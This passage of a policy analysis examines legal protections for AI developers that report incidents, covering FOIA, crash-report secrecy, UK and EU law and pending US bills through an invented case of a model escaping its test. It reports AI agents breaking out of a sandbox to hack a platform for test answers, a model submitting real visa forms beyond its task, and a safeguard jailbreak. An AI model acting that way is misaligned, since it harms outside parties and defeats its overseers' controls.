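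Alder's test results are probably not a trade secret under FOIA, because they describe what the product does, as the airbag data did. They could still be confidential commercial information. But developers often publish summaries of such tests when they release a model, and if Alder does so, it would be harder for it to claim that it customarily keeps the results private.

CAISI's own results might not qualify, because Exemption 4 covers only information obtained from a person outside the federal government. In 1969 a court ordered the release of hearing-aid test results because government staff had run the tests on government equipment; the manufacturers had supplied only the hearing aids. But in 2004 a federal appeals court in California protected inspectors' notes on the weight, color and sugar content of a company's raisins. More recently, the D.C. Circuit upheld a ruling that protected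 FAA comments from which others could have worked out an aircraft manufacturer's own information.

A plain score for how well the model answers questions about pathogens resembles the hearing-aid tests. A report that explains Alder's safeguards, or quotes its technical documents, would be easier to protect. CAISI could also classify dangerous details under Exemption 1, which covers national security secrets, or withhold drafts and internal advice under Exemption 5. These exemptions protect the government's interests, so Alder could not count on CAISI to use them.

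### Redacted reports of car crashes

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates road safety, has required companies since 2021 to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. When it issued the order, the agency said that the reports generally do not contain confidential business information, but it let companies claim confidentiality for three fields, according to Hogan Lovells (2021), a law firm: the version of the driving software, whether the car was within the conditions the system was designed for, and the narrative of what happened. Consumer Reports notes in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* that the June 2025 version of the order still allows all three claims, and objects that researchers and the public need the narratives to understand how crashes occur.

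Tesla's narrative for every robotaxi crash carried the same notice that it might contain confidential business information, while Waymo, Zoox and the other operators of automated cars gave detailed accounts, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, has often criticized Tesla's secrecy.

According to Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public*, Tesla's main argument is that competitors could use the data to judge how well each version of its software works and perhaps count the crashes linked to each system. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), a letter to NHTSA about its answers to an audit of late crash reports, Tesla also argued that release would help competitors improve their own software and investigations, and that "nefarious actors" could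 use the information to smear its brand. It added that NHTSA had a long history of treating such information as confidential.

*The Washington Post* sued NHTSA for its data on crashes involving driver-assistance systems. In March 2026 a federal judge ruled that the agency had lawfully withheld Tesla's software versions and narratives, but had not yet justified withholding other manufacturers' information or Tesla's data on driving conditions. The *Post* argued that Tesla drivers can already see data about their own cars, but the judge said this did not make the combined data public. The judge also relied on the fact that NHTSA had regularly granted Tesla's requests for secrecy, which gave the company reason to expect that it would continue to do so, FOIA Advisor reports. An agency that routinely approves such requests can therefore make it harder to refuse later ones.

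In May 2026 Tesla refiled its reports on all 17 robotaxi crashes with the narratives visible. Several described another driver hitting a stopped Tesla. In two others a remote operator had taken control of the car and driven it into an obstacle, once a metal fence at 8 miles per hour and once a construction barricade at 9. None of the narratives that Electrek reproduces explains how the software makes decisions. By withholding the narratives, Tesla had kept the public from learning about a specific safety problem, crashes under remote operators' control, while protecting few apparent secrets. It had also given up the chance to show that many of the crashes were not its fault.

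This is good evidence of overuse for the robotaxi narratives. It is weaker for driver assistance, where there are many more crashes and a competitor could learn more by combining narratives with software versions. In a separate 2025 case, a judge accepted that further releases about Tesla can be more harmful because of what is already public, according to the Justice Department's *Greenspan v. DOT*. But the driver-assistance redactions cover serious events too. Electrek counted in August 2026 that Tesla still hid the three fields in 99.9% of its crash reports. One report concerned a fatal crash at 104 miles per hour on a road that Tesla had classed as a street, with the automation confirmed active. Electrek could not tell from the report whether the system was designed for that road.

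NHTSA did not need to offer secrecy to get these reports, because companies have to file them. Under the 1992 rule, the agency would have had to show that releasing them would cause the kind of harm described in *National Parks*. Since 2019, the foreseeable-harm rule has partly served the same purpose, but a company's habit of secrecy now helps its case for keeping reports from the public. An AI institute could avoid that effect by requiring a short public account of every incident and accepting secrecy claims only for specific technical details, with reasons given.

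### Britain and the European Union

The UK's AI Security Institute belongs to a government department, so the Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to it. Under section 41, an authority may withhold information that it obtained from someone else if that person or another could sue for breach of confidence over its release. The information does not have to be commercial. Alder's email would therefore have a better chance of protection in the UK than in the US, if Alder gave it in confidence. Section 41 is an absolute exemption, so the institute does not have to weigh the public interest separately. But the law of confidence has its own public-interest defense, and a requester could argue that the public ought to know about an ignored warning.

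Section 43 covers trade secrets and anything whose release would be likely to prejudice someone's commercial interests. It could apply to the institute's own test results, which section 41 would not normally cover because the institute did not obtain them from Alder. But the institute must still release the information unless the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure, a test American agencies do not have to apply under Exemption 4. Requesters can complain to the Information Commissioner, an independent regulator who can order release, so the institute cannot guarantee secrecy by contract. Parliament could guarantee it by statute, because section 44 exempts anything whose disclosure another law prohibits, much as Exemption 3 does.

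Article 78 of the EU AI Act, in force since August 2025, requires the European Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they learn, including trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need for their work, and must protect the data with adequate cybersecurity and delete them when they are no longer needed. The public can still request documents from the Commission under a separate EU regulation, but the Commission may refuse if release would undermine commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

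Article 78 requires authorities to keep companies' information confidential but does not give companies immunity. The Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models, and the article does not stop it from relying on confidential information they supply. The article also preserves authorities' existing rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, so confidentiality alone would not prevent an authority from warning Brook, though the article does not require it to do so.

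## What existing law and pending bills offer AI developers

Current law offers a developer that reports a danger in its own model little protection beyond confidentiality, unless the danger is a cyber threat that CISA 2015 covers. Two bills in Congress would require developers to report. The AI Incident Reporting Act would bar anyone from using a report in a case against the developer that filed it, while the FRONTIER Act would still allow a plaintiff or a state attorney general to do so.

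### State laws

California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have each passed a law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. New York's takes effect in January 2027. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law and lets developers redact sensitive details from the safety documents they have to publish. Neither provision would stop a prosecutor from using Alder's report or stop Brook from suing.

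California also sets a high threshold for mandatory reports. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, state officials said the incident did not meet that threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify the European authorities. Alder's escape was much smaller, so California would probably not require a report. If Alder filed one anyway, its lawyers would have to check whether the exemption covers voluntary reports.

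### What the White House has asked for

On June 2, 2026, President Trump issued an executive order asking developers for early access to their models, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Mollenkamp's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* reports that the reviews are voluntary. An executive order could commit agencies to restraint, but it could not bind a court hearing Brook's lawsuit. The White House had not published its testing framework by September, so outsiders could not tell whether it had made even that commitment.

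In October the administration began to describe reporting as an obligation. Anthropic had disclosed that a model, told to fill in a practice copy of a government form, found the real form on a State Department website when the practice copy failed to load. The model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The Super Intelligence Force responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It also warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

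The Force has not said what would happen to a company that did not report an incident, at least in the Axios account relayed by UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the Force, said in October that it was considering mandatory reporting. He also said that developers are responsible when their products hack a website, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Emil Michael, a senior War Department official, is designing the reporting process, and the Force is due to give the president its recommendations in February 2027.

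Clayton's remarks offer companies nothing in exchange for reporting. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, from the news page of the software vendor Emergent, claims that the Force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. That claim is unconfirmed. If it is right, federal policy is moving toward a penalty waiver, but each agency would still have to adopt it.

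### Voluntary channels for incidents and near misses

The closest thing to a voluntary national reporting hub is a set of channels that three agencies described in October: NIST, the National Security Agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. They published voluntary practices for developers who train and test AI agents. Hoefer summarizes two of their definitions:

- A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, and those actions compromise the controls its operator set to limit the task or preserve human oversight. It counts even if nobody outside the company is affected.
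- A control near miss is an event that did not become an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

The agencies exclude cases in which an attacker directs the model, for example by hiding instructions in text it reads. Alder's escape fits the first definition well. So do the visa applications, even though the model used a public form and hacked nothing.

Voluntary guidance cannot create binding limits on how shared information is used or bar its use as evidence. A developer that reported directly to NIST might also lose the liability shield in CISA 2015.

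The guidance also asks developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, analyze root causes and write an after-action report before restarting the system. These records help engineers prevent the next escape. Hoefer points out that a candid report would be just as useful to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor, because it can show what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew.

### The AI Incident Reporting Act

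Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on June 25, 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give the Commerce Department 180 days to decide which models and developers could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. Those developers would then have to report a listed event within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that it had occurred.

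The list covers much more than break-ins. It includes:

- a model's attempts to evade oversight, get past safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorized access to systems;
- theft of a model's weights, and some attempted thefts;
- capabilities that could materially help someone mount serious cyberattacks or build chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- evidence that a model can, without prompting, greatly speed up AI research, if the developer believes this could have serious implications for security or public safety;
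- serious near misses that only luck or an outsider prevented.

Under the bill, a developer that found its model could help a novice make a biological weapon would have to report the finding and would get the bill's protections. CISA 2015 does not cover such findings.

Each report would have to describe the event, say when the developer discovered it and identify any known safeguard failure or other cause. A developer could file what it knew at first and add more later. In return, the bill would give it four protections:

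- FOIA and state and local public-records laws would not apply to what it submits. The bill cites Exemption 3 by number, as Congress has required of new secrecy statutes since 2009.
- Submitting information would not waive trade secret protection or lawyer-client privilege.
- Nobody could demand the report, or use it, in a civil, criminal or administrative case against the developer. The same goes for material that the developer created solely to prepare the report.
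- No federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it.

These limits are stricter than those in CISA 2015, because they also cover unlawful activities and criminal prosecutions.

The bill has three exceptions. Agencies could use a report to respond to a risk to national security or public safety. Commerce could use it to enforce the reporting duty itself. Anyone could still hold the developer liable for the event by using information "obtained independently of the report".

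The last exception leaves open whether it covers evidence that investigators seek because of a report. Suppose an investigator reads in Alder's report that the model escaped on a certain night, then subpoenas the network logs for that night. Alder would argue that the investigator knew what to ask for only because of the report. The government would argue that the logs already existed and would have shown the same thing without it. The FAA's rule for pilots avoids much of this dispute because it also covers information derived from a report.

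The bill also protects only the developer that files the report. A prosecutor could use the report against one of the developer's employees or against another company the report mentions. ASRS, by contrast, protects the pilot but not the airline.

The bill also has no liability shield. If Alder attached logs containing data about Brook's customers to its report, those customers could sue Alder for sharing it. They would have difficulty proving the disclosure because they could not use the report as evidence, and Alder could argue that the law had required it to report.

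Commerce would also have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours of receiving a report of an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. FOIA does not apply to Congress, and the bill sets no confidentiality rule for the members who are informed.

The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety advocacy group, praised the bill, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

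### Alder under Moran's bill

If Commerce has designated Alder and its model, the escape seems to fall under the first item on the list. But the bill excludes behavior that a developer draws out solely through a test designed to provoke it, if the model is not in production deployment and the behavior does not suggest that the model would act the same way once deployed.

So Alder's duty to report may depend on what it was testing. If engineers were measuring the model's coding skill, the exclusion would not apply, and Alder would have seven days to report. If they were testing whether the model would try to escape, Alder could argue that it had no duty to report, even though the model had reached a real company's server, because the exclusion makes no exception for harm to outsiders.

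Suppose Alder reports. It would probably have to disclose that an engineer had spotted the gap three weeks earlier, because the bill asks for known causes. Under CISA 2015 it could have left that out. The bill would then treat Alder's documents differently:

| Document | Could Brook obtain it from Alder in a lawsuit? |
|---|---|
| The report, with drafts and notes made only for it | No |
| The engineer's email | Yes, because it existed before the report and served another purpose |
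| The lawyers' memorandum | Probably not, because privilege would survive the submission |
| An after-action report of the kind the federal guidance recommends | Probably, because Alder would also write it to fix the problem |

Moran's bill would therefore stop Alder's report from adding to Brook's evidence, but it would not protect what Alder already had in its files. The after-action report is the most awkward case. A company that wrote one candid report for both its engineers and Commerce would lose the protection because the report would serve two purposes, so its lawyers would probably tell it to write a separate report for each.

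Prosecutors could not use the report against Alder itself, but they could use it against the manager who ignored the engineer's warning, if he had committed a crime.

Commerce could use the report to enforce the deadline. If Alder filed on the twelfth day, its report would show that it was five days late, and the bill allows a fine of up to $2 million for each day late. If Alder filed nothing and Brook discovered the intrusion after 30 days, the maximum fine would be $46 million.

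If Commerce saw a risk to public safety, it could warn Brook, but the bill would not require it to. Commerce might not consider an intrusion into one hosting firm's server such a risk.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Scott Franklin (R-FL) proposed H.R. 9925 on July 23, with Lori Trahan (D-MA) among the five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill grew out of a June discussion draft that would have had CAISI set up the reporting system and given developers 15 days to report. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) cuts the deadline to 72 hours and sends the reports to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

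The duty would apply to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would have to report a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- unauthorized access to the model's weights, or their alteration or theft;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as one involving death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property damage;
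- loss of control of the model;
- deception by the model to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. Large developers would send Commerce a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

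Developers would file incident reports through a confidential channel, and Commerce would have to limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The department's annual report to Congress would describe incidents only in anonymous, aggregated form. The bill offers developers no other protection for these reports. It would not limit the use of a report against the company that filed it, keep the report out of evidence, preserve privilege or bar suits over the act of reporting.

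State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports. They could sue developers that broke the reporting rules for up to $1 million per violation per day, and could use the reports to bring cases under ordinary state laws, which the bill leaves in force. Each state that opted in would hold its own copy, and the bill, unlike Moran's, does not exempt those copies from state public-records laws. Unless a state had a suitable exemption, a journalist could use its public-records law to request reports that Commerce had kept secret.

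The bill's FOIA exemption covers only material from the independent audits in section 5, not the incident reports in section 4. If a journalist requested Alder's incident report, Commerce would have to rely on Exemption 4 to withhold it. Commerce's promise of confidentiality would help, but only for commercial information. The audit exemption refers to FOIA as a whole and does not cite Exemption 3, so a requester could argue that it fails the citation rule Congress set in 2009. A court might still enforce the plain words.

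The bill gives its strongest legal protection to auditors. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed auditor. Nobody could sue that auditor over losses from a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by its willful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The sponsors presumably fear that no firm would otherwise take the work. The auditor would also have to report the developer's failures to Commerce, but the bill would not extend its protection to a developer that reports on itself.

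The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's development or use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill doesn't limit how the government uses the information developers report, so the Secretary could base that order on the developer's own report. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day.

The bill's sponsors also intend it to preempt SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Developers would then report to the federal government instead of three states, but the federal secrecy rule would be weaker than California's.

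### Alder under the FRONTIER Act

Alder would first have to decide whether it had lost control of its model, because the escape fits none of the other three categories well. The bill does not define loss of control. Alder could argue that it kept control because its engineers stopped the test the next morning. Commerce could answer that Alder did not control the model while it was on someone else's server overnight.

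If Alder had to report, it would have 72 hours. The bill requires the report to include the date, the reason the event counts as a critical safety incident, whether it involved internal use, and anything else Commerce adds by regulation. Unless Commerce required the report to cover causes, Alder could leave out the engineer's email.

Alder's lawyers would advise it to do so. Brook could demand the report in a lawsuit and read it to a jury. The attorney general of Brook's home state might receive a copy, then ask why nobody had fixed the filter. If Alder attached the lawyers' memorandum, the memorandum could lose its privilege, because the bill has no clause to preserve it. Silence would still be risky, since the maximum fine after 30 days would be $27 million.

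If Alder were large enough to need an auditor, Commerce could order a special assessment after the escape. The auditor's detailed account would be exempt from FOIA, but Alder's own short report of the same event would not be.

Congress could also pass both bills as written. Alder would then owe the same department two reports on the escape. Brook could use one of them against Alder, but not the one required by Moran's bill.

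### Warnings to rivals and other proposals

Neither bill would let Alder warn its competitors without antitrust risk. Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, drafted an antitrust exemption in June as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would let companies exchange information in good faith about certain AI risks. These are much broader than the cyber threats in CISA 2015 and include help with biological weapons, loss of human control over a model and, in some cases, distillation attacks.

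Latta's exemption would also let companies agree to delay a model, which the exemption in CISA 2015 probably does not. Alder and its rivals could hold back their next models until they repaired their filters, if they first described the risk and the planned delay in writing to the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission. The government would have to keep that notice secret and could use it only to decide whether to seek an injunction.

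The protection is limited. A company facing an antitrust suit would have to prove that it acted in good faith and exclusively for safety, and the exemption would disappear if either agency determined that the companies were acting in bad faith or were unreasonably anticompetitive. A cautious company might therefore share the repair but avoid any agreement on timing. It is unconfirmed whether the House adopted the amendment.

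The RISE Act would offer developers a safe harbor from liability in return for openness. Unlike the other proposals, it would reduce developers' underlying liability, so Brook might have to bear the loss.

In November, Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. It would create a board to investigate major cyber and AI incidents. The board would have no power to regulate or punish, and its reviews would not assign civil or criminal liability. Unlike the rule for airline crashes, that promise alone would not keep a review out of court, and Brook could learn a great deal from a review even if it assigned no blame.

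### The protections compared

The table compares what CISA 2015 and the three main proposals offer a developer for a report or warning that they cover.

| Protection | CISA 2015 | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act | Latta amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty waiver | None | None | None | None |
| Use limit | Regulators may not use it against lawful activities; prosecutors may use it for listed crimes | No regulation, enforcement or prosecution of the developer based on the report | None | Only for notices of a planned delay |
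| Bar on evidence in private suits | None | Yes | None | None |
| Liability shield | Yes, if the company follows the Act's rules on sharing | None | None for developers; auditors get immunity | None |
| Disclosure exemption | Yes | Yes, including state records laws | Audit material only | Only for notices of a planned delay |
| Privilege survives | Yes | Yes | No rule | No rule |
| Antitrust exemption | Threat indicators and defensive measures | None | None | AI risks and agreed delays, if the company proves good faith |
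| Suits over the event | Allowed | Allowed, with independent evidence | Allowed | Allowed |

None of the four contains a penalty waiver of the kind that pilots and airlines receive, although Moran's bill comes closest.

### After the midterms

Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when its term ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. In the new Congress, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

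The FRONTIER Act has the clearest prospects, though its form may change. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and said the House could vote on a combined AI package in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By December 1, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that her version would expand incident reporting and override only state laws less strict than the federal one. None of the changes they list would protect a developer's report.

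Moran will be in the minority, which makes his bill harder to pass. But he has Democratic allies in George Whitesides and Don Beyer, who co-chair the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with him, and more than two dozen House members have joined. Moran and his allies could combine the two bills by adding his use limit and bar on evidence to Trahan's text, without changing its deadline or recipient.

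Latta's amendment could still become law this year if the final defense bill includes it. The RISE Act and the ROOT CAUSE Act will lapse with the others unless Congress passes them first.

Some Democrats also want to increase developers' liability for the harms themselves. One House member has floated a draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. If Congress passed that draft and the FRONTIER Act as it now stands, Brook could sue more easily and use Alder's own report to prove the case.

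## Would protection make AI developers disclose more?

The argument for protecting AI developers that report dangers to an institute depends on five claims:

1. Developers have safety information that institutes cannot get in any other way.
2. Fear of legal consequences is a main reason they withhold it.
3. Legal protection removes that fear.
4. A plain legal duty to report would bring in less information, or worse.
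5. The gain in safety is worth more than the accountability the public loses.

If any step in this argument is weak, the government should offer something different. For example, if developers would report without protection, the government would gain nothing by giving up enforcement powers.

### What only the developer knows

An institute can test for itself how well a model writes malicious code, but it has much more trouble learning what happened inside the company that developed it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that developers tell governments about, among other things, upcoming training runs, the results of internal safety tests, near misses, and failures of their own safety procedures. An institute would see little of this by examining the finished model.

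The difference is greatest for models that a company uses internally before release. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, expect it to grow as developers use their best models to speed up their own research. Their main example is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well agents built on two of its models, one of them unreleased, could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the filters that normally block such activity and confined the agents to an environment with no internet access. The agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw, got online and broke into Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test.

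OpenAI published a summary, but outsiders could not tell from it how hard the environment was to escape, what instructions the agents had received, how quickly OpenAI noticed, or whether it had seen similar incidents before. Only OpenAI could answer those questions, and an institute would need the answers to judge how likely another escape was.

But Hugging Face detected the break-in and disclosed it on July 16, five days before OpenAI said that its agents were responsible. Victims, customers and independent researchers often know part of what happened. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), a longer version of a study of nine industries, gives the example of wildlife hitting commercial aircraft. One study estimated that 91% of these collisions are reported to the FAA, mostly through one reporting system but with contributions from at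 least ten others.

So institutes depend on developers mainly for information about near misses, the causes of incidents and anything involving unreleased models. They need developers less to learn about flaws in released models or harm to outsiders. In the invented case, Brook could eventually report the intrusion into its server, but only Alder could report that an engineer had warned about the filter.

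Developers have mostly decided for themselves what to disclose. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, reviewed the incident policies of leading developers and found no information on a framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Anthropic had promised to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than its second safety level required, and Google DeepMind said that it aimed to share information about serious unmitigated risks. The companies may have had unpublished internal procedures. OpenAI, for example, told the reviewers that it had formal response plans, but a response plan does not commit a company to telling anyone about an incident.

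### Why companies stay quiet

Sean McGregor began work in 2018 on what became the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. He expected companies and governments to contribute their own records, but eight years later they have not done so in the way he hoped. He blames product liability in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor 2026). A person who sues over a defective product has to show harm, and a company's incident records document harm. The most useful records, which are detailed and honest about what went wrong, are also the ones a plaintiff's lawyer would most like to obtain.

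McGregor thinks the danger is growing. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while about 2,000 similar lawsuits awaited the outcome. He also notes that companies do collect user complaints, bug reports and flagged flaws, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm".

He has spent years watching companies decline to contribute, so his account of their behavior carries weight. But his explanation for it is an inference, since he cites no survey of developers. His database is also public, and a company that refuses to contribute to it might still talk to an institute in confidence.

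Evidence from other industries offers some support for the idea that protection would increase disclosure. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared reporting systems in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They report that individuals and companies commonly name legal uncertainty and fear of liability among their top reasons for not reporting.

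However, Kolt and colleagues identify four obstacles to disclosure, and legal liability is only one of them. Several members of the group worked at Google DeepMind, so their list is partly a developer's view of why it is reluctant to disclose.

| Why a developer might hold back | What might help |
|---|---|
| Rivals could learn its commercial secrets | A disclosure exemption, and giving rivals only the risk information and not the design |
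| Its reputation could suffer | Removing its name before anyone outside government sees the report |
| The report could expose it to legal liability | A use limit, a bar on evidence or a liability shield |
| Rivals might stay silent while it takes the risk | A joint commitment to report, backed by deposits that companies forfeit if they do not take part in good faith |

None of the six legal protections solves the last problem. An antitrust exemption would let rivals agree to report, but it would not make any of them do so.

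### The companies that reported anyway

OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face break-in without any promise of protection, and perhaps without any legal duty to do so. California officials said that the break-in fell below their reporting threshold. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the New York and Illinois laws, which define reportable incidents as California's does, would cover it either, because it injured nobody and caused limited financial damage.

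This counts against the claim that legal fear keeps developers silent, but OpenAI's choice was unusual because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and investigators might have traced it. The invented case shows how much the chance of being traced matters. On the earlier figures, reporting costs Alder $21 million, with $20 million for Brook's claim and $1 million for a suit over the logs. Suppose Alder would lose $10 million in customers and official goodwill, on top of Brook's claim, if someone exposed an intrusion it had hidden. If Brook has a one-in-four chance of finding out, silence costs Alder an expected $7.5 million. If Brook has already noticed the intrusion and has a nine-in-ten chance of tracing it, silence costs an expected $27 million, and Alder will report without any protection.

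Anthropic's disclosure that a model had submitted visa applications to the State Department is better evidence of willingness to report, because officials might never have connected 20 incomplete forms with an AI company. However, the legal risk was probably small, since nobody had lost much. The Super Intelligence Force still responded with a stern warning.

The disclosed incidents are also a biased sample. Outsiders cannot count the incidents that companies kept to themselves, and those are the ones that legal fear would have affected.

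The disclosures better support a narrower claim, that a developer may admit an incident others are likely to discover but say little about its causes. Arnold and Llerena warn that while reporting stays voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. OpenAI's summary left out the details that would show whether the company had been careless. OpenAI may have withheld them on legal advice, or it may not have finished investigating. Either way, an institute would learn more if protection led developers to share those details rather than another summary.

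### The order against Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models within days of learning about a flaw. On June 9 the company had released Fable 5, a version of its more capable Mythos model with added safeguards, especially against use in cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak that got past some of those safeguards.

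Officials learned about the flaw from Amazon. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the researchers told Anthropic promptly. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the flaw to White House officials on a call scheduled to discuss something else. They encouraged him to speak to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day, adding that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading model. Nolan relies on two people familiar with Amazon, and Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* cites one unnamed source for Jassy's involvement. Amazon declined to confirm the talks, according to Techzine's *Amazon warned government about Anthropic models*.

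The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the flaw or withdraw the models. The Commerce Department then barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could comply only by turning both models off for everyone. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter had given no specific details of the security concern. It described the technique as asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix its flaws, and said that other public models could find the same minor vulnerabilities. Techzine reported that David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, said the government had acted only after concluding that Anthropic had not done enough about the problem.

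The department lifted the controls on June 30, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). Neither side explained what Anthropic had changed.

This episode cannot show what happens to a developer that reports on itself, but it does show that a disclosure may cost a developer more through lost products than through fines or lawsuits. Anthropic lost both products for more than two weeks, shortly after filing paperwork to list its shares. A penalty waiver would not have helped, because the government presented its order as a security measure. Even the AI Incident Reporting Act, which proposes the strictest limits on how agencies may use reports, lets them use a report to respond to a national security risk.

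The order could make developers more or less willing to disclose flaws. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours in total testing Fable 5's safeguards, and that cooperation did not protect Anthropic from the order. Another developer might therefore fix a narrow flaw without reporting it. But it would also know that a customer, investor or rival could tell the government first, and officials would then hear someone else's account before its own.

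The government also restricts models when nobody has reported a flaw. Gold reports that the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners because of what the model could do. A developer cannot avoid this kind of restriction by staying quiet about flaws, although it might be tempted to understate its test results.

Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It did not ask for immunity. A published procedure would address the fear of sudden restrictions better than immunity, because the developer would know in advance what evidence officials need, how long it has to answer and how to get a restriction lifted. The government would also keep its power to act.

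### Whether protection removes the fear

The closest comparison for a bar on evidence is in healthcare. In a survey published in 2005, which Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to submit incident reports if nobody could obtain the reports for a lawsuit. The physicians' predictions about their own behavior are weaker evidence than an observed change in the number of reports would be.

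Congress offered that protection the same year in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act. A hospital can send accounts of errors, and its analysis of them, to a patient safety organization, which studies such reports and has no power to punish. With narrow exceptions, nobody can demand these documents for a lawsuit or use them as evidence. The protection does not cover a patient's medical records, so an injured patient can still sue and use those records as evidence.

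Hospitals can choose whether to work with a patient safety organization. The health department's inspector general found in 2019 that more than half of general hospitals did. A large minority still did not, 14 years after Congress created the privilege.

Courts have also disagreed about documents that serve two purposes. Florida requires hospitals to keep records of serious medical errors and gives patients a constitutional right to see them. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), the state's supreme court held that the federal privilege did not cover reports that Florida law already required. But in 2024 a federal appeals court held in *In re BayCare Medical Group* that a document could be privileged even if the hospital also used it for something else.

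An AI developer would face the same uncertainty over its after-action reports under the AI Incident Reporting Act. Until courts resolve it, a company's lawyers will probably advise it to write those reports on the assumption that a plaintiff might read them.

A protected reporting system can fail even when a trusted party receives the reports, as happened with railroads. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a confidential system for reporting near misses, modeled on ASRS and also run by NASA. Only 23 of about 800 American railroad companies took part, and some of those left because they thought it did not work, according to Wei and Heim. These figures do not show what share of railroad workers could use the system, but most companies evidently did not see enough benefit in joining, despite the protections.

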